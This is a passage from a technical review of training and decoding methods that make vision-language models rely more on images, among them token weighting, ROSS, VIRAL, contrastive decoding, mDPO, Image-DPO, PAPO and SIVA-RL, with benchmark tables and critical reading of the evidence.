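| Open-Qwen2VL 2B | 59% | 78.6 → 79.7 | 69.0 → 70.0 | 29.8% → 27.7% |

All four models improved a little while training on far fewer tokens, but it is less clear that concentrating the loss on visual words caused the improvement. For the smaller LLaVA model, the threshold was −0.021, so the method mainly removed tokens that the image had made harder to predict, and articles with a gain of 0.03 stayed in the loss. The larger model's threshold was 0.046, which would exclude such articles.

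Lee and Hwang also tested the steps separately on the smaller model. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, it scored 65.5 with all the data, 56.0 with a random 70% of the examples and 57.6 with the 70% that had the highest gain. Adding token selection raised the score to 66.3. Choosing examples by gain was only slightly better than choosing them at random, and most of the recovery came from choosing tokens. Lee and Hwang did not compare this with masking the same number of tokens at random, so some of the benefit might come from masking itself. The large drop with random examples is also odd, because in experiments by Dong and colleagues, a version of the same model lost only about 3 points on MMBench when it trained on a random 15% of the data.

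The best evidence of better grounding comes from a test with misleading text. Lee and Hwang gave the smaller LLaVA model an image, a question and a false description that supported a wrong answer. The model scored 32.1% after ordinary training and 42.3% after selective training, although both versions scored about 78% without the false description. Selective training therefore made the model's answers more invariant to irrelevant text. The test does not measure sensitivity to the image, because the image stays the same. Lee and Hwang report no results for the trained models on counterfactual pairs or with the images removed.

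### Weighting words that text alone cannot predict

Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea earlier, when a model first learns from captions. They keep every token but change its weight. A language model that has trained on captions without images estimates how predictable each token is, and the weight is:

weight = (1 − P(token | earlier tokens)) / average of this value over the caption

Suppose a caption has two tokens, with text-only probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The numerators are 0.1 and 0.9, and dividing them by their average of 0.5 gives weights of 0.2 and 1.8, so the second token counts nine times as much as the first.

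This formula can give a high weight to a word that is hard to predict but not visible in the image. In a caption about a vase, the method gave "ceramic" a value of 0.55 before averaging, but gave the artist's first name 0.98. The address and price of the house would get high weights for the same reason. Visual information gain avoids this error because the image does not make the price any easier to predict, so the gain is close to zero. However, if the scoring model cannot yet recognize a detail, the gain will be low even when the image determines the word.

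Despite this weakness, the weighting improved scores on six benchmark measures by a relative average of 19% for a model with a CLIP encoder and 8% for a model without a separate vision encoder. The 19% figure comes from models fine-tuned on instructions for only 20 steps. After 1,000 steps, the average improvement over ordinary pretraining fell to about 9%.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving rare words more weight, a useful control because it changes the weights without estimating what text can predict. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present in an image, ordinary pretraining scored 68.7%, rare-word weighting 70.4% and their own method 75.0%, so the choice of weights mattered. But they measured only benchmark scores, which do not show how much of the gain would remain without the images. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) applies token weighting to reinforcement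 learning.

### Selecting whole examples

VisNec, from Dong and colleagues, also uses the difference between the losses with and without the image, but only to choose training examples. To compute the loss without the image, it blocks attention to the visual tokens instead of blurring the image. It discards every example whose loss the image does not lower, groups the rest into 20 clusters of similar questions, and keeps the examples in each cluster whose loss the image lowers most. The clusters prevent one kind of task from dominating the selection.

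Dong and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 15% of LLaVA-1.5's training data. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, relative to training on all the data:

| How the examples were chosen | Relative score |
|---|---|
| At random | 94.2% |
| By loss without the image | 95.6% |
| By loss with the image | 94.0% |
| By the difference, without clusters | 97.0% |
| By the difference, within clusters | 100.2% |

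Selecting examples by the difference between the two losses worked better than selecting by either loss alone. This supports the concern about weighting words only by how hard they are to predict from text, although Dong and colleagues selected examples for fine-tuning rather than tokens for pretraining. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL's relative score to 102–104% at three model sizes, compared with 98–99% for random selection.

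On another dataset, Vision-Flan, the selected 15% gave a relative score of 115.8%. More accurate labels could explain much of this score, because examples with a negative gain often have wrong labels. In one such example from LLaVA's data, the answer to "Is it outdoors?" is "Yes" although the picture shows a furnished room.

The individual scores also give little reason to think that the model trained on Vision-Flan relied more on images. Accuracy rose most on ScienceQA, from 55.6% to 74.5%. Lee and Hwang found that images tended to make the correct answers on this benchmark harder to predict, so a model can improve on it without using images more. On POPE, where the image matters more, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.0%. Dong and colleagues removed the images when scoring the training data but did not test the trained models without images.

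### Reconstructing the image

Choosing better words to train on still leaves the visual tokens without targets. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that models therefore lose visual details that the training text does not mention. For example, a caption about people holding a large flag does little to train a model to preserve the flag's colour.

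In experiments, the visual tokens inside LLaVA quickly became less similar to its vision encoder's features. Later layers could store the same information in another form, so this does not prove that information is lost. But adding the encoder's output back halfway through the language model improved most benchmark scores, which suggests that some useful information had become harder to access.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning*, address this by training the model to preserve enough information to reconstruct the image. Their method, ROSS, adds the following steps to ordinary training:

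1. A frozen image autoencoder compresses the image into a set of vectors, z.
2. The method adds random noise ε to these vectors.
3. A small network, the denoiser, receives the noisy vectors and the language model's outputs at the visual tokens, and predicts the noise.
4. The error in this prediction becomes a second loss, which trains both the denoiser and the language model.

The total loss is:

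loss = text loss + average of ‖denoiser(noisy z, visual outputs, noise level) − ε‖²

The denoiser can predict the noise better when the visual outputs contain details of the original image. Reconstructing compressed vectors worked better than reconstructing pixels, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a model can predict many of them without learning much about the content. The extra loss lengthens training by about 10%, and the finished model does not need the denoiser.

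ROSS had its largest effect on MMVP, a benchmark of paired photographs that CLIP encodes similarly despite a visible difference. With a CLIP encoder, the score rose from 28.0% to 36.0% for one language model and from 29.3% to 42.0% for another. The questions have two options, so scores this far below 50% suggest that the benchmark uses a form of pair accuracy, in which a pair counts only if both answers are correct. However, the paired photographs differ in more than one way, so they are not as well controlled as edited images.

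Wang and colleagues also included a control that used the denoiser for a different task. They added 102,000 captioned images to the training data and trained one model to generate these images from their captions instead of reconstructing its input images.

| Training | POPE | MMVP | ChartQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss only | 86.2 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 74.4 |
| Reconstructing all images | 87.6 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 75.2 |
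| Reconstructing only the added images | 87.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 74.9 |
| Generating the added images | 85.4 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 73.9 |

Generation, which also adds an image loss and a denoiser, did not help, so the gain depended on reconstructing the image the model had received.

In another experiment, similar to an image-removal test, Wang and colleagues trained models on photographs together with depth maps, which show how far away each point is, and tested them with and without the maps. With ordinary training, the average score was 55.0% without the maps and 53.6% with them, so the models gained nothing from the maps. With ROSS, the average was 57.7% without the maps and 66.1% with them. This is good evidence that ROSS made the models use the maps, although it does not show how much they relied on the photographs.

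Results from other researchers are less favourable. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) retrained ROSS with LLaVA-1.5's encoder and language model, and concluded that encoding more visual information may not make a model more robust to changes in the data. When Chen and colleagues tried reconstruction during pretraining, accuracy on MMStar fell from 30.9% to 27.3%. But they trained only the connector, so the language model could not learn to preserve more detail.

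### Matching the features of another vision model

Yoon and colleagues' own method, VIRAL, does not reconstruct the image. It trains the visual tokens in the middle of the language model to match the features of a separate vision model, the teacher:

loss = text loss − λ × average of cos(P(eᵢ), yᵢ)

Here, eᵢ is visual token i at layer 16 of 32, and yᵢ is the teacher's feature for the same part of the image. P is a small network that converts eᵢ into the same form as yᵢ. The cosine is 1 when P's output and yᵢ point in the same direction, so better matches lower the loss. The usual teacher is DINOv2, which learned from images without text.

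Yoon and colleagues tried several teachers with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. What's Up tests whether a model understands the positions of objects.

| Teacher | CV-Bench | MMVP | What's Up | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 28.2% | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| CLIP (the model's own encoder) | 59.5% | 29.3% | 44.5% | 88.1% |
| DINOv2 | 59.7% | 33.3% | 48.6% | 88.3% |
| Segment Anything | 57.6% | 30.3% | 49.8% | 88.3% |
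| Depth Anything v2 | 58.6% | 28.7% | 47.3% | 88.7% |

Matching CLIP gives the model no new visual information, because the model already receives CLIP's features. The improvement with CLIP as the teacher therefore suggests that preserving existing information helps. DINOv2 was the better teacher on MMVP and What's Up, so part of its benefit probably comes from the additional information in a second vision model's features. *Mind the Heads* (2026), which aligns individual attention heads with a teacher, found that using the model's own encoder as the teacher was mostly ineffective.

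All the teachers raised the POPE score by a similar amount, so any extra loss might have done the same. Yoon and colleagues do not report a run with a meaningless teacher, which would test this. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) includes this control for the robot model π0.5. Alignment with an untrained network lowered the robot's success rate from 84% to 81% in the standard setting and from 58% to 7% in a randomised one. At least in that model, alignment does not help with just any teacher.

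Yoon and colleagues also tested whether their models used the arrangement of the image. They shuffled the visual tokens before passing them to the language model and asked 788 spatial questions:

| Vision encoder | Training | Correct, normal order | Correct, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary | 400 | 374 |
| CLIP | VIRAL | 414 | 360 |
| SigLIP 2 | Ordinary | 374 | 353 |
| SigLIP 2 | VIRAL | 436 | 353 |

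With SigLIP 2, VIRAL led by 62 correct answers when the visual tokens were in their normal order and by none after they were shuffled. Its whole advantage on these questions therefore depended on the tokens' spatial arrangement and could not have come from better guessing based on the text. The test does not show which part of the image mattered, or whether VIRAL would help when the image contradicts a strong prior, since a model can preserve a detail and still give the usual answer.

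Other methods use words as the targets for visual tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains each visual token to assign a higher probability to words that describe its part of the image. *DV-SFT* (2026) does this with the words printed in the image. These targets are closer to the language model's normal task than another model's features are, but they preserve only what the chosen words describe.

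### Combining visual targets with missing words

A model trained with visual targets can still predict an answer from the text before it. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (Ghatkesar and Venkatesh, 2025) therefore combines a visual loss with hiding some of the text. The visual loss trains the outputs at the visual tokens to match the features of I-JEPA, a separate vision model trained only on images. To hide text, the method replaces the first five text tokens of each training input, and a random 20% of the rest, with a blank token. The model must still predict the original words. With fewer words to guess from, it can reduce its loss more by using the image.

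They also gave visual tokens and text tokens separate weights inside the language model, because predicting the next word and describing the current part of an image are different tasks. Finally, they added artificial pictures of objects on a grid, with questions about the objects' positions. They tested these changes on SpatialEval, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, adding one at a time:

| Training | Grids | Mazes | Maps | Photographs |
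|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| + visual loss | 31.3% | 17.0% | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| + blank tokens | 30.1% | 22.9% | 47.1% | 52.6% |
| + artificial grids | 41.1% | 26.3% | 55.2% | 53.3% |
| Final model | 50.8% | 35.0% | 55.1% | 52.6% |

The visual loss improved three of the four scores. Blank tokens raised the maze score but lowered the other three, so there is little evidence that hiding text improved grounding in general. The artificial grids raised all four scores, with the largest gain on the benchmark's own grids, where familiarity with the format may have helped. The final model also has separate weights and a newer vision encoder, and the table does not isolate their effects.

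Ghatkesar and Venkatesh also measured the loss on text that depends heavily on images. It fell from 3.59 to 3.48 with the visual loss and blank tokens, to 3.20 with separate weights, and to 2.96 with the newer encoder. Most of the improvement came from the changes to the architecture. Even on such text, a model can lower its loss by learning the usual phrasing, and they report only the loss with images. Measuring it without images as well would have shown how much of the improvement depended on them.

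## Training on the difference between the original and an altered image

Lee and Hwang choose training data by comparing a model's predictions with and without the image. The same comparison can also change a model's answers directly. The model processes an image and an altered copy of it, and the method amplifies the differences between the two outputs. Researchers have tried this during text generation, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Most of these methods assume that altering the image removes visual evidence and leaves the language prior in place.

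### Subtracting the output for a noisy image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, apply the idea to a finished model. For each new token, the model computes its scores (logits) twice, once with the original image and once with a copy covered in random noise:

adjusted scores = (1 + α) × scores with original image − α × scores with noisy image

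A softmax then turns the adjusted scores into probabilities. The setting α controls the strength of the correction and is usually 1. The method needs no training, but it has to run the model twice for every token. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that the method fails to preserve grounding over long answers.

When Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the usual colours, yellow and green, became more probable. The output for the noisy image should therefore give an estimate of the model's prior. Suppose the prior favours "yellow" over "black" by 2 in log-odds, and the clear image shifts this by 1.5 towards "black". Ordinary decoding still favours "yellow" by 0.5, which gives it a probability of 62%. If the noisy image leaves only the prior, doubling the log-odds for the clear image and subtracting those for the noisy one gives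 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, and the probability of "yellow" falls to 27%.

Written out in general, the result is:

adjusted log-odds = prior + (1 + α) × evidence from the image

The method therefore keeps the prior and, with α = 1, counts the visual evidence twice. This would make an ideal observer too confident in the image, so the method should help only when a model gives the image too little weight.

Subtraction can also promote an absurd word because the noisy image made it even less probable than the original image did. To prevent this, a plausibility constraint excludes every token whose probability given the original image is below a tenth of the most probable token's.

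On POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, the full method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0% to 80.9% when they were objects that usually accompany those in the picture. The baseline was sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability.

### What produced the gain

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, repeated the test with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They also recorded how often LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes", the correct answer to half the questions. The photographs come from COCO and GQA.

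| POPE questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| COCO, random objects | Greedy, noisy image only | 76.7% | 28.2% |
| COCO, random objects | Contrastive | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, likely objects | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA, likely objects | Greedy, noisy image only | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| GQA, likely objects | Contrastive | 78.0% | 63.3% |

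Given only the noisy image, the model answered "no" more often, perhaps because it could no longer see the object. Subtracting the noisy-image scores therefore pushed answers towards "yes". This helped on the COCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it had said "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains comparable to contrastive decoding.

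The plausibility constraint explains most of the improvement over sampling. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a mobile phone that was not in the picture, and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would therefore give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The constraint excludes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model always answers correctly. This makes sampling almost equivalent to greedy decoding, whether or not the method subtracts anything.

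Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction singles out wrong answers. They took the POPE questions to which a model answered "yes" and checked whether the subtraction lowered "yes" more when the object was absent. Ranking the questions by the size of this shift separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. Probes could detect from the eighth layer onwards whether the object was present, so the model contained the information, but the subtraction did not use it.

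Self-introspective decoding, a related method that uses the least informative visual tokens for the comparison, separated the answers somewhat better, scoring 0.691. But it raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.61 on average even when the object was absent, so it strengthened the errors it was meant to correct. In captioning, greedy decoding alone produced most of the reported improvement. Replacing the difference between the two outputs with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

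### Preferring the original image in training

A model that trains on the difference might learn to use it more selectively. The first such methods built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. DPO gives each answer a reward that measures how much more probable it has become since training began:

reward = β log [ P(answer | image, question) / P₀(answer | image, question) ]

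Here P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer's reward rises above the rejected one's:

DPO loss = − log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

The model receives the image in both cases, but it can often lower this loss using the text alone, for example if the preferred answers tend to be longer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested this by training Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs of answers, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images did as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination.

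Their remedy adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

image loss = − log σ(reward with original image − reward with altered image)

If training makes an answer more probable by the same factor whatever the image shows, both rewards rise equally and this loss stays the same, so the model can't lower it by preferring an answer for its text alone. The model could still lower the loss by making the answer much less probable with the altered image and slightly less probable with the original. A third term, called an anchor, discourages this by penalising the model when the preferred answer's reward with the original image is below zero.

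The table shows how much each term contributes for Bunny. The last column gives the share of responses on the Object HalBench benchmark that mention an object not in the image.

| Training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Responses with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO + image loss | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| DPO + image loss + anchor (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

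The image loss contributed more than the anchor, but the two worked best together. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question categories, questions with false assumptions about the image. Scores in that category rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This gain is consistent with greater reliance on the image, but a model that had only become more willing to contradict the user would also improve.

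Some of the drop in hallucinations may come from describing less of each image. On a third benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered 74.1% of the objects in the images with DPO and 67.4% with mDPO. LLaVA-1.5's coverage fell less, from 55.1% to 52.4%, while its share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench fell from 49.0% to 35.7%.

The choice of altered image also affected the results, and a random crop of less than 20% of the original worked best. With these small crops, 27.0% of Bunny's responses contained hallucinations, compared with 40.7% with unrelated images. An unrelated image usually shows different objects, so the model can reject it without checking details. But training with small crops could teach a model to lower its confidence whenever an image looks cropped.

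### A benchmark on which text alone fails

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, Image-DPO, and a benchmark called ViLP. Each of ViLP's 300 questions comes with three images, mostly made with image generators. One image matches common knowledge and two contradict it. Each question begins with a fact that suggests the expected answer. In one example, the fact is that soccer balls are usually spheres, and the question is what shape the large ball in the picture is. The correct answers for the three images are "sphere", "cube" and "torus".

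ViLP's main score is accuracy on its 600 unexpected images. Without images, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92.3% of the questions and scored 0.0% on this measure. A high score on ViLP is therefore much better evidence that a model reads the image than a high score on most benchmarks. With the images, GPT-4o scored 66.17%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored 70.0%, and people scored 98.3%.

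The leading fact affected the models differently. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model improved from 29.7% to 37.7%, as one would expect if the fact had misled the model, but GPT-4o fell to 56.0%. They suggest that the fact had helped GPT-4o identify what the question was about.

Image-DPO keeps the question and answer fixed and trains the model to prefer the original image to an altered one. Its objective has the same form as mDPO's image loss, except that Luo and colleagues write it with probability ratios instead of their logarithms. The model being trained produces the questions and answers, many about newly generated images. Luo and colleagues then pair each image with copies that are blurred, pixelated or edited to change their content.

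Luo and colleagues compared Image-DPO with ordinary DPO, which varies the answer and not the image, and with several controls. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Unexpected images | Expected images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same generated data | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary DPO with altered images | 31.0% | – |
| Image-DPO without generated pictures | 31.2% | – |
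| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 75.0% |

Ordinary DPO on the same kinds of image gained only 1.3 points, so practice with altered images did not explain Image-DPO's gain. Accuracy also rose on the expected images, so the model had not simply learned to avoid the obvious answer. But the effect is small: Image-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO is 17 of the 600 questions, and without generated pictures the method did no better than ordinary DPO.

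A second model, Cambrian-8B, improved more, from 8.7% to 20.8%. ViLP accepts only one-word answers, and before training the model broke that rule in 62% of cases. Part of its improvement may therefore come from following instructions better. Without the leading facts, it broke the rule less often and improved less, from 32.5% to 39.3%.

With blurring and pixelation, a model can also lower the loss through a shortcut, by becoming less confident whenever a picture looks degraded. Only the edits that change the content force the model to use what the picture shows.

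### Reinforcement learning and PAPO

Many recent vision-language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which samples answers and rewards those an automatic check finds correct. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model generates several answers to the same question about an image.
2. An answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
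3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training makes every token in an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. It limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model.

If two of five answers are correct, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. A correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise benchmark scores even without images in training.

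Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors that Qwen2.5-VL-3B made after GRPO training. They attributed 67% of them to misreading the image, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for dependence on the image. It hides a random 60% of the image patches and measures how much this changes the probabilities of the answer:

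objective = GRPO objective + γ × KL(output with original image ‖ output with masked image)

Training maximises this objective. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the original image, and 0.5 each with the masked one, the KL divergence is 0.19. If masking doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero. The method needs no extra labels because it only compares the model's own predictions for the two images.

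Because KL divergence has no upper limit, training can keep increasing it even as the model's answers become less accurate, if its weight γ is too large. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.9 with the original image, lowering its probability with the masked image from 0.1 to 0.001 adds about 4 to the divergence without changing the model's answers about real images.

Wang, Guo and colleagues observed such a collapse, in which models inserted unrelated words into their reasoning and their rewards fell sharply. Larger models were more prone to it. A weight of 0.02 was safe for the 3-billion-parameter model but made the 7-billion-parameter model collapse. Blacking out the whole image also made models collapse sooner. At a weight of 0.04, the smaller model's average accuracy dropped to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO.

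As the collapse developed, the model's predictions became more spread out, with both the original and the masked image. Entropy measures this spread, so the researchers added a penalty on each entropy:

penalty = η₁ × entropy with original image + η₂ × entropy with masked image

The double penalty prevented the collapse for the larger model at a weight of 0.02 but not at 0.04. Penalising only the entropy with the masked image delayed the collapse without preventing it. Penalising only the entropy with the original image kept training stable, but using both penalties gave better accuracy.

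### How much of PAPO's gain came from the image

With GRPO, PAPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy on four vision-dependent benchmarks from 43.0% to 45.6%, and the larger model's from 54.1% to 59.4%. Gains on less vision-dependent benchmarks were smaller, at 1.0 to 1.5 points, as one would expect from a method that improves the use of images. But three quarters of the larger model's gain on the vision-dependent benchmarks came from one test of counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

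PAPO's largest improvement was 8 points on the vision-dependent benchmarks, compared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The DAPO baseline collapsed late in training, so the gain partly reflects PAPO's more stable training.

The researchers also repeated their error analysis and found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO. This is more direct evidence of better perception than accuracy is, although it depends on people's judgment of what went wrong in each answer.

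Another method, NoisyRollout, provides a useful comparison because it uses altered images without rewarding a difference. It adds answers generated from moderately distorted images to the group that GRPO learns from. For the smaller model, the averages were:

| Training | Vision-dependent benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| GRPO + NoisyRollout | 44.8% | 50.6% |
| PAPO | 45.6% | 49.9% |
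| PAPO + NoisyRollout | 48.4% | 51.9% |

NoisyRollout alone achieved a higher overall average than PAPO and came within a point of it on the vision-dependent benchmarks. Gains of this size are therefore possible without rewarding the difference. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that they help in partly different ways.

### Choosing what to reward

PAPO hides patches at random, so it may reward a model for depending on irrelevant parts of the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues tried hiding the most prominent objects instead, but this worked less well. *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suppresses the visual cues that matter most for the answer and reports gains of 1.3 to 2.1% over PAPO. The results may differ because prominent objects aren't always relevant to the question.

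PAPO also applies its reward to every token, including words like "therefore" that need no visual information. Other methods use the difference between the two outputs to decide which tokens or answers should count most. *Anchoring What Matters* (2026) averages the KL divergence over all the tokens of an answer and treats a high average as a sign of visual grounding. But an answer could score highly by describing many irrelevant details. *VC-OPD* (2026) uses the signal from altered images in on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them.

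A different approach rewards perception separately from the final answer. Visionary-R1, for example, has the model describe the image before reasoning, then rewards the description. Wang, Guo and colleagues object that such methods separate perception from reasoning too rigidly and often need another model to judge the descriptions.

*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compares several of these methods using checklists of questions about what geometry diagrams show. The checklists measure perception more directly than final answers, which also depend on reasoning. The paper's own method, MSPO, produced 7,084 correct checklist responses, only 175 (2.5%) more than PAPO.

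### When an altered image should not change the answer

PAPO rewards a model for responding differently to the masked image on every example. Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *SIVA-RL*, tested whether one rule can suit all examples. They took 200 questions from each of nine benchmarks and kept the 906 that a model answered correctly with the original image. They then altered each image in three ways:

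| Alteration | Answer became wrong | Answer stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image black | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Random patches masked | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Patches swapped | 61.8% | 38.2% |

Even a black image left almost a third of the outcomes unchanged. Those answers must have come from the text or from luck. With masking or swapping, an answer may also stay the same because the alteration missed the relevant part of the image. In that case the model should keep its answer, and a loss that pushes the two outputs apart would train it to depend on irrelevant content. SIVA-RL therefore aims to make the model sensitive to the alteration in some examples and invariant to it in others.

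Patch swapping divides the image into cells of 28 by 28 pixels, each corresponding to one visual token. It marks 60% of the cells as candidates, and each candidate has a 75% chance of being replaced, so about 45% of the image changes. The replacements come from unmarked cells in the same image, at least a set distance away. This disrupts local details and positions but preserves the image's overall colours and style, which makes the alteration harder to recognise than a black patch.

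**Routing by reward drop.** A frozen copy of the current model answers each question four times with the original image and four times with the altered one. The method uses an example only if the average reward with the original image is at least 0.75. It then calculates:

drop = average reward with original image − average reward with altered image

The sensitivity weight rises from 0 at a drop of 0.05 to 1 at a drop of 0.5. The invariance weight falls from 1 at no drop to 0 at a drop of 0.05. If all four answers are correct with the original image and three are correct with the altered one, the drop is 0.25, so the example gets a sensitivity weight of 0.44 and an invariance weight of 0.

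Four answers are a small sample, so chance affects this decision. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with either image. Among the cases that pass the 0.75 threshold, about 39% would still show a drop, and the method would treat them as examples for sensitivity. Most would get only partial weight, which is an advantage over a yes-or-no rule.

**Two margins.** The method next measures how much the alteration changes the probabilities of the answers that the model generated from the original image. For each token, z is its log-probability with the altered image minus its log-probability with the original. The divergence D is the average of exp(z) − z − 1 over all tokens, which is zero when nothing changes. The two losses are:

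sensitivity loss = sensitivity weight × max(0, 0.05 − D)

invariance loss = invariance weight × max(0, D − 0.01)

A divergence D of 0.05 corresponds to every token becoming about 28% less probable with the altered image, and a D of 0.01 to about 13%. Once D exceeds 0.05, the sensitivity loss is zero and no longer trains the model to increase D. PAPO's reward has no such limit, so it needs other safeguards against collapse.

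Both losses treat the probabilities with the original image as fixed, so they directly change only how the model responds to altered images. Any improvement on unaltered images has to come indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for both.

### Results of SIVA-RL

The model was first trained for 200 steps to respond differently to every patch-swapped image, as in PAPO, and then for another 100 steps with routing. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained with GRPO, average accuracy on the vision-dependent benchmarks rose from 42.97% to 50.60%. Counting again accounted for more than half of the gain, but each of the other three benchmarks also improved by at least 3 points.

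The next table sets these results beside PAPO's. "General" refers to the less vision-dependent benchmarks.

| Algorithm and model size | Vision-dependent: ordinary | PAPO | SIVA-RL | General: ordinary | PAPO | SIVA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| GRPO, 7B | 54.1% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DAPO, 3B | 49.1% | 52.9% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
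| DAPO, 7B | 51.8% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 57.6% | 65.8% | 65.4% |

SIVA-RL beat ordinary training in every case, but its advantage over PAPO on vision-dependent benchmarks was large only for the smallest model with GRPO. In the other three cases, it was less than 1 point. If routing mainly improved the use of images, SIVA-RL's advantage over PAPO should be greatest on these benchmarks, but it was greater on the general benchmarks with GRPO at 7B and DAPO at 3B.

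Tang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, using the smallest model with GRPO:

| Training | Vision-dependent | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Random masking, one rule for all examples | 45.6% | 49.9% |
| Patch swapping, one rule for all examples | 46.9% | 50.4% |
| Patch swapping, then routing for sensitivity only | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Patch swapping, then routing for both | 50.6% | 53.9% |

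The last two rows provide the clearest evidence for invariance training, which added 1.9 points on vision-dependent benchmarks. The value of routing as a whole is harder to judge. The figures for ordinary GRPO and random masking are identical to those in the PAPO paper, so they probably come from there rather than from new runs under the same conditions. The routing stage also raised the batch size for sampling answers from 256 to 512. The paper includes no run that continued the first stage under the new settings, so it is unclear how much the additional training contributed.

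Tang and colleagues warn against treating a change in outcome as proof of what the model used. Patch swapping may make an answer wrong by removing the relevant evidence or by making the image look strange. An answer may stay correct because the alteration was irrelevant, enough evidence remained, or the model had guessed from the text. They describe the outcomes as routing signals, "not certificates of semantic invariance, causal attribution, or visual grounding".

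Guessing from the text is a particular problem for the invariance loss. If a model ignores the image and guesses correctly, altering the image does not lower its reward, so the loss trains it to keep its output stable when the image changes. Requiring the original answer to be correct does not prevent this, because a guess can be correct.

Tang and colleagues are similarly cautious about their medical results. SIVA-RL with GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on four medical benchmarks to 62.5%, from 49.9% before any reinforcement learning. Medical questions often include symptoms and laboratory results, so the model may have learned to use those better. The researchers recommend checking whether such gains persist with text only or with blank images, but they do not report these checks for their trained models.

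## Reinforcement learning on tasks that cannot be solved without looking

Ye and colleagues used blind training to measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning in geometry depends on the training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Depending on the run, each problem came with its diagram, a caption of the diagram, a plain grey canvas or no image at all. They then tested all the models on 601 new problems. The results are averages over three runs:

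| Training | Accuracy with diagrams | Share of the full gain | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – | 6.8% |
| With diagrams | 41.3% | 100% | 10.4% |
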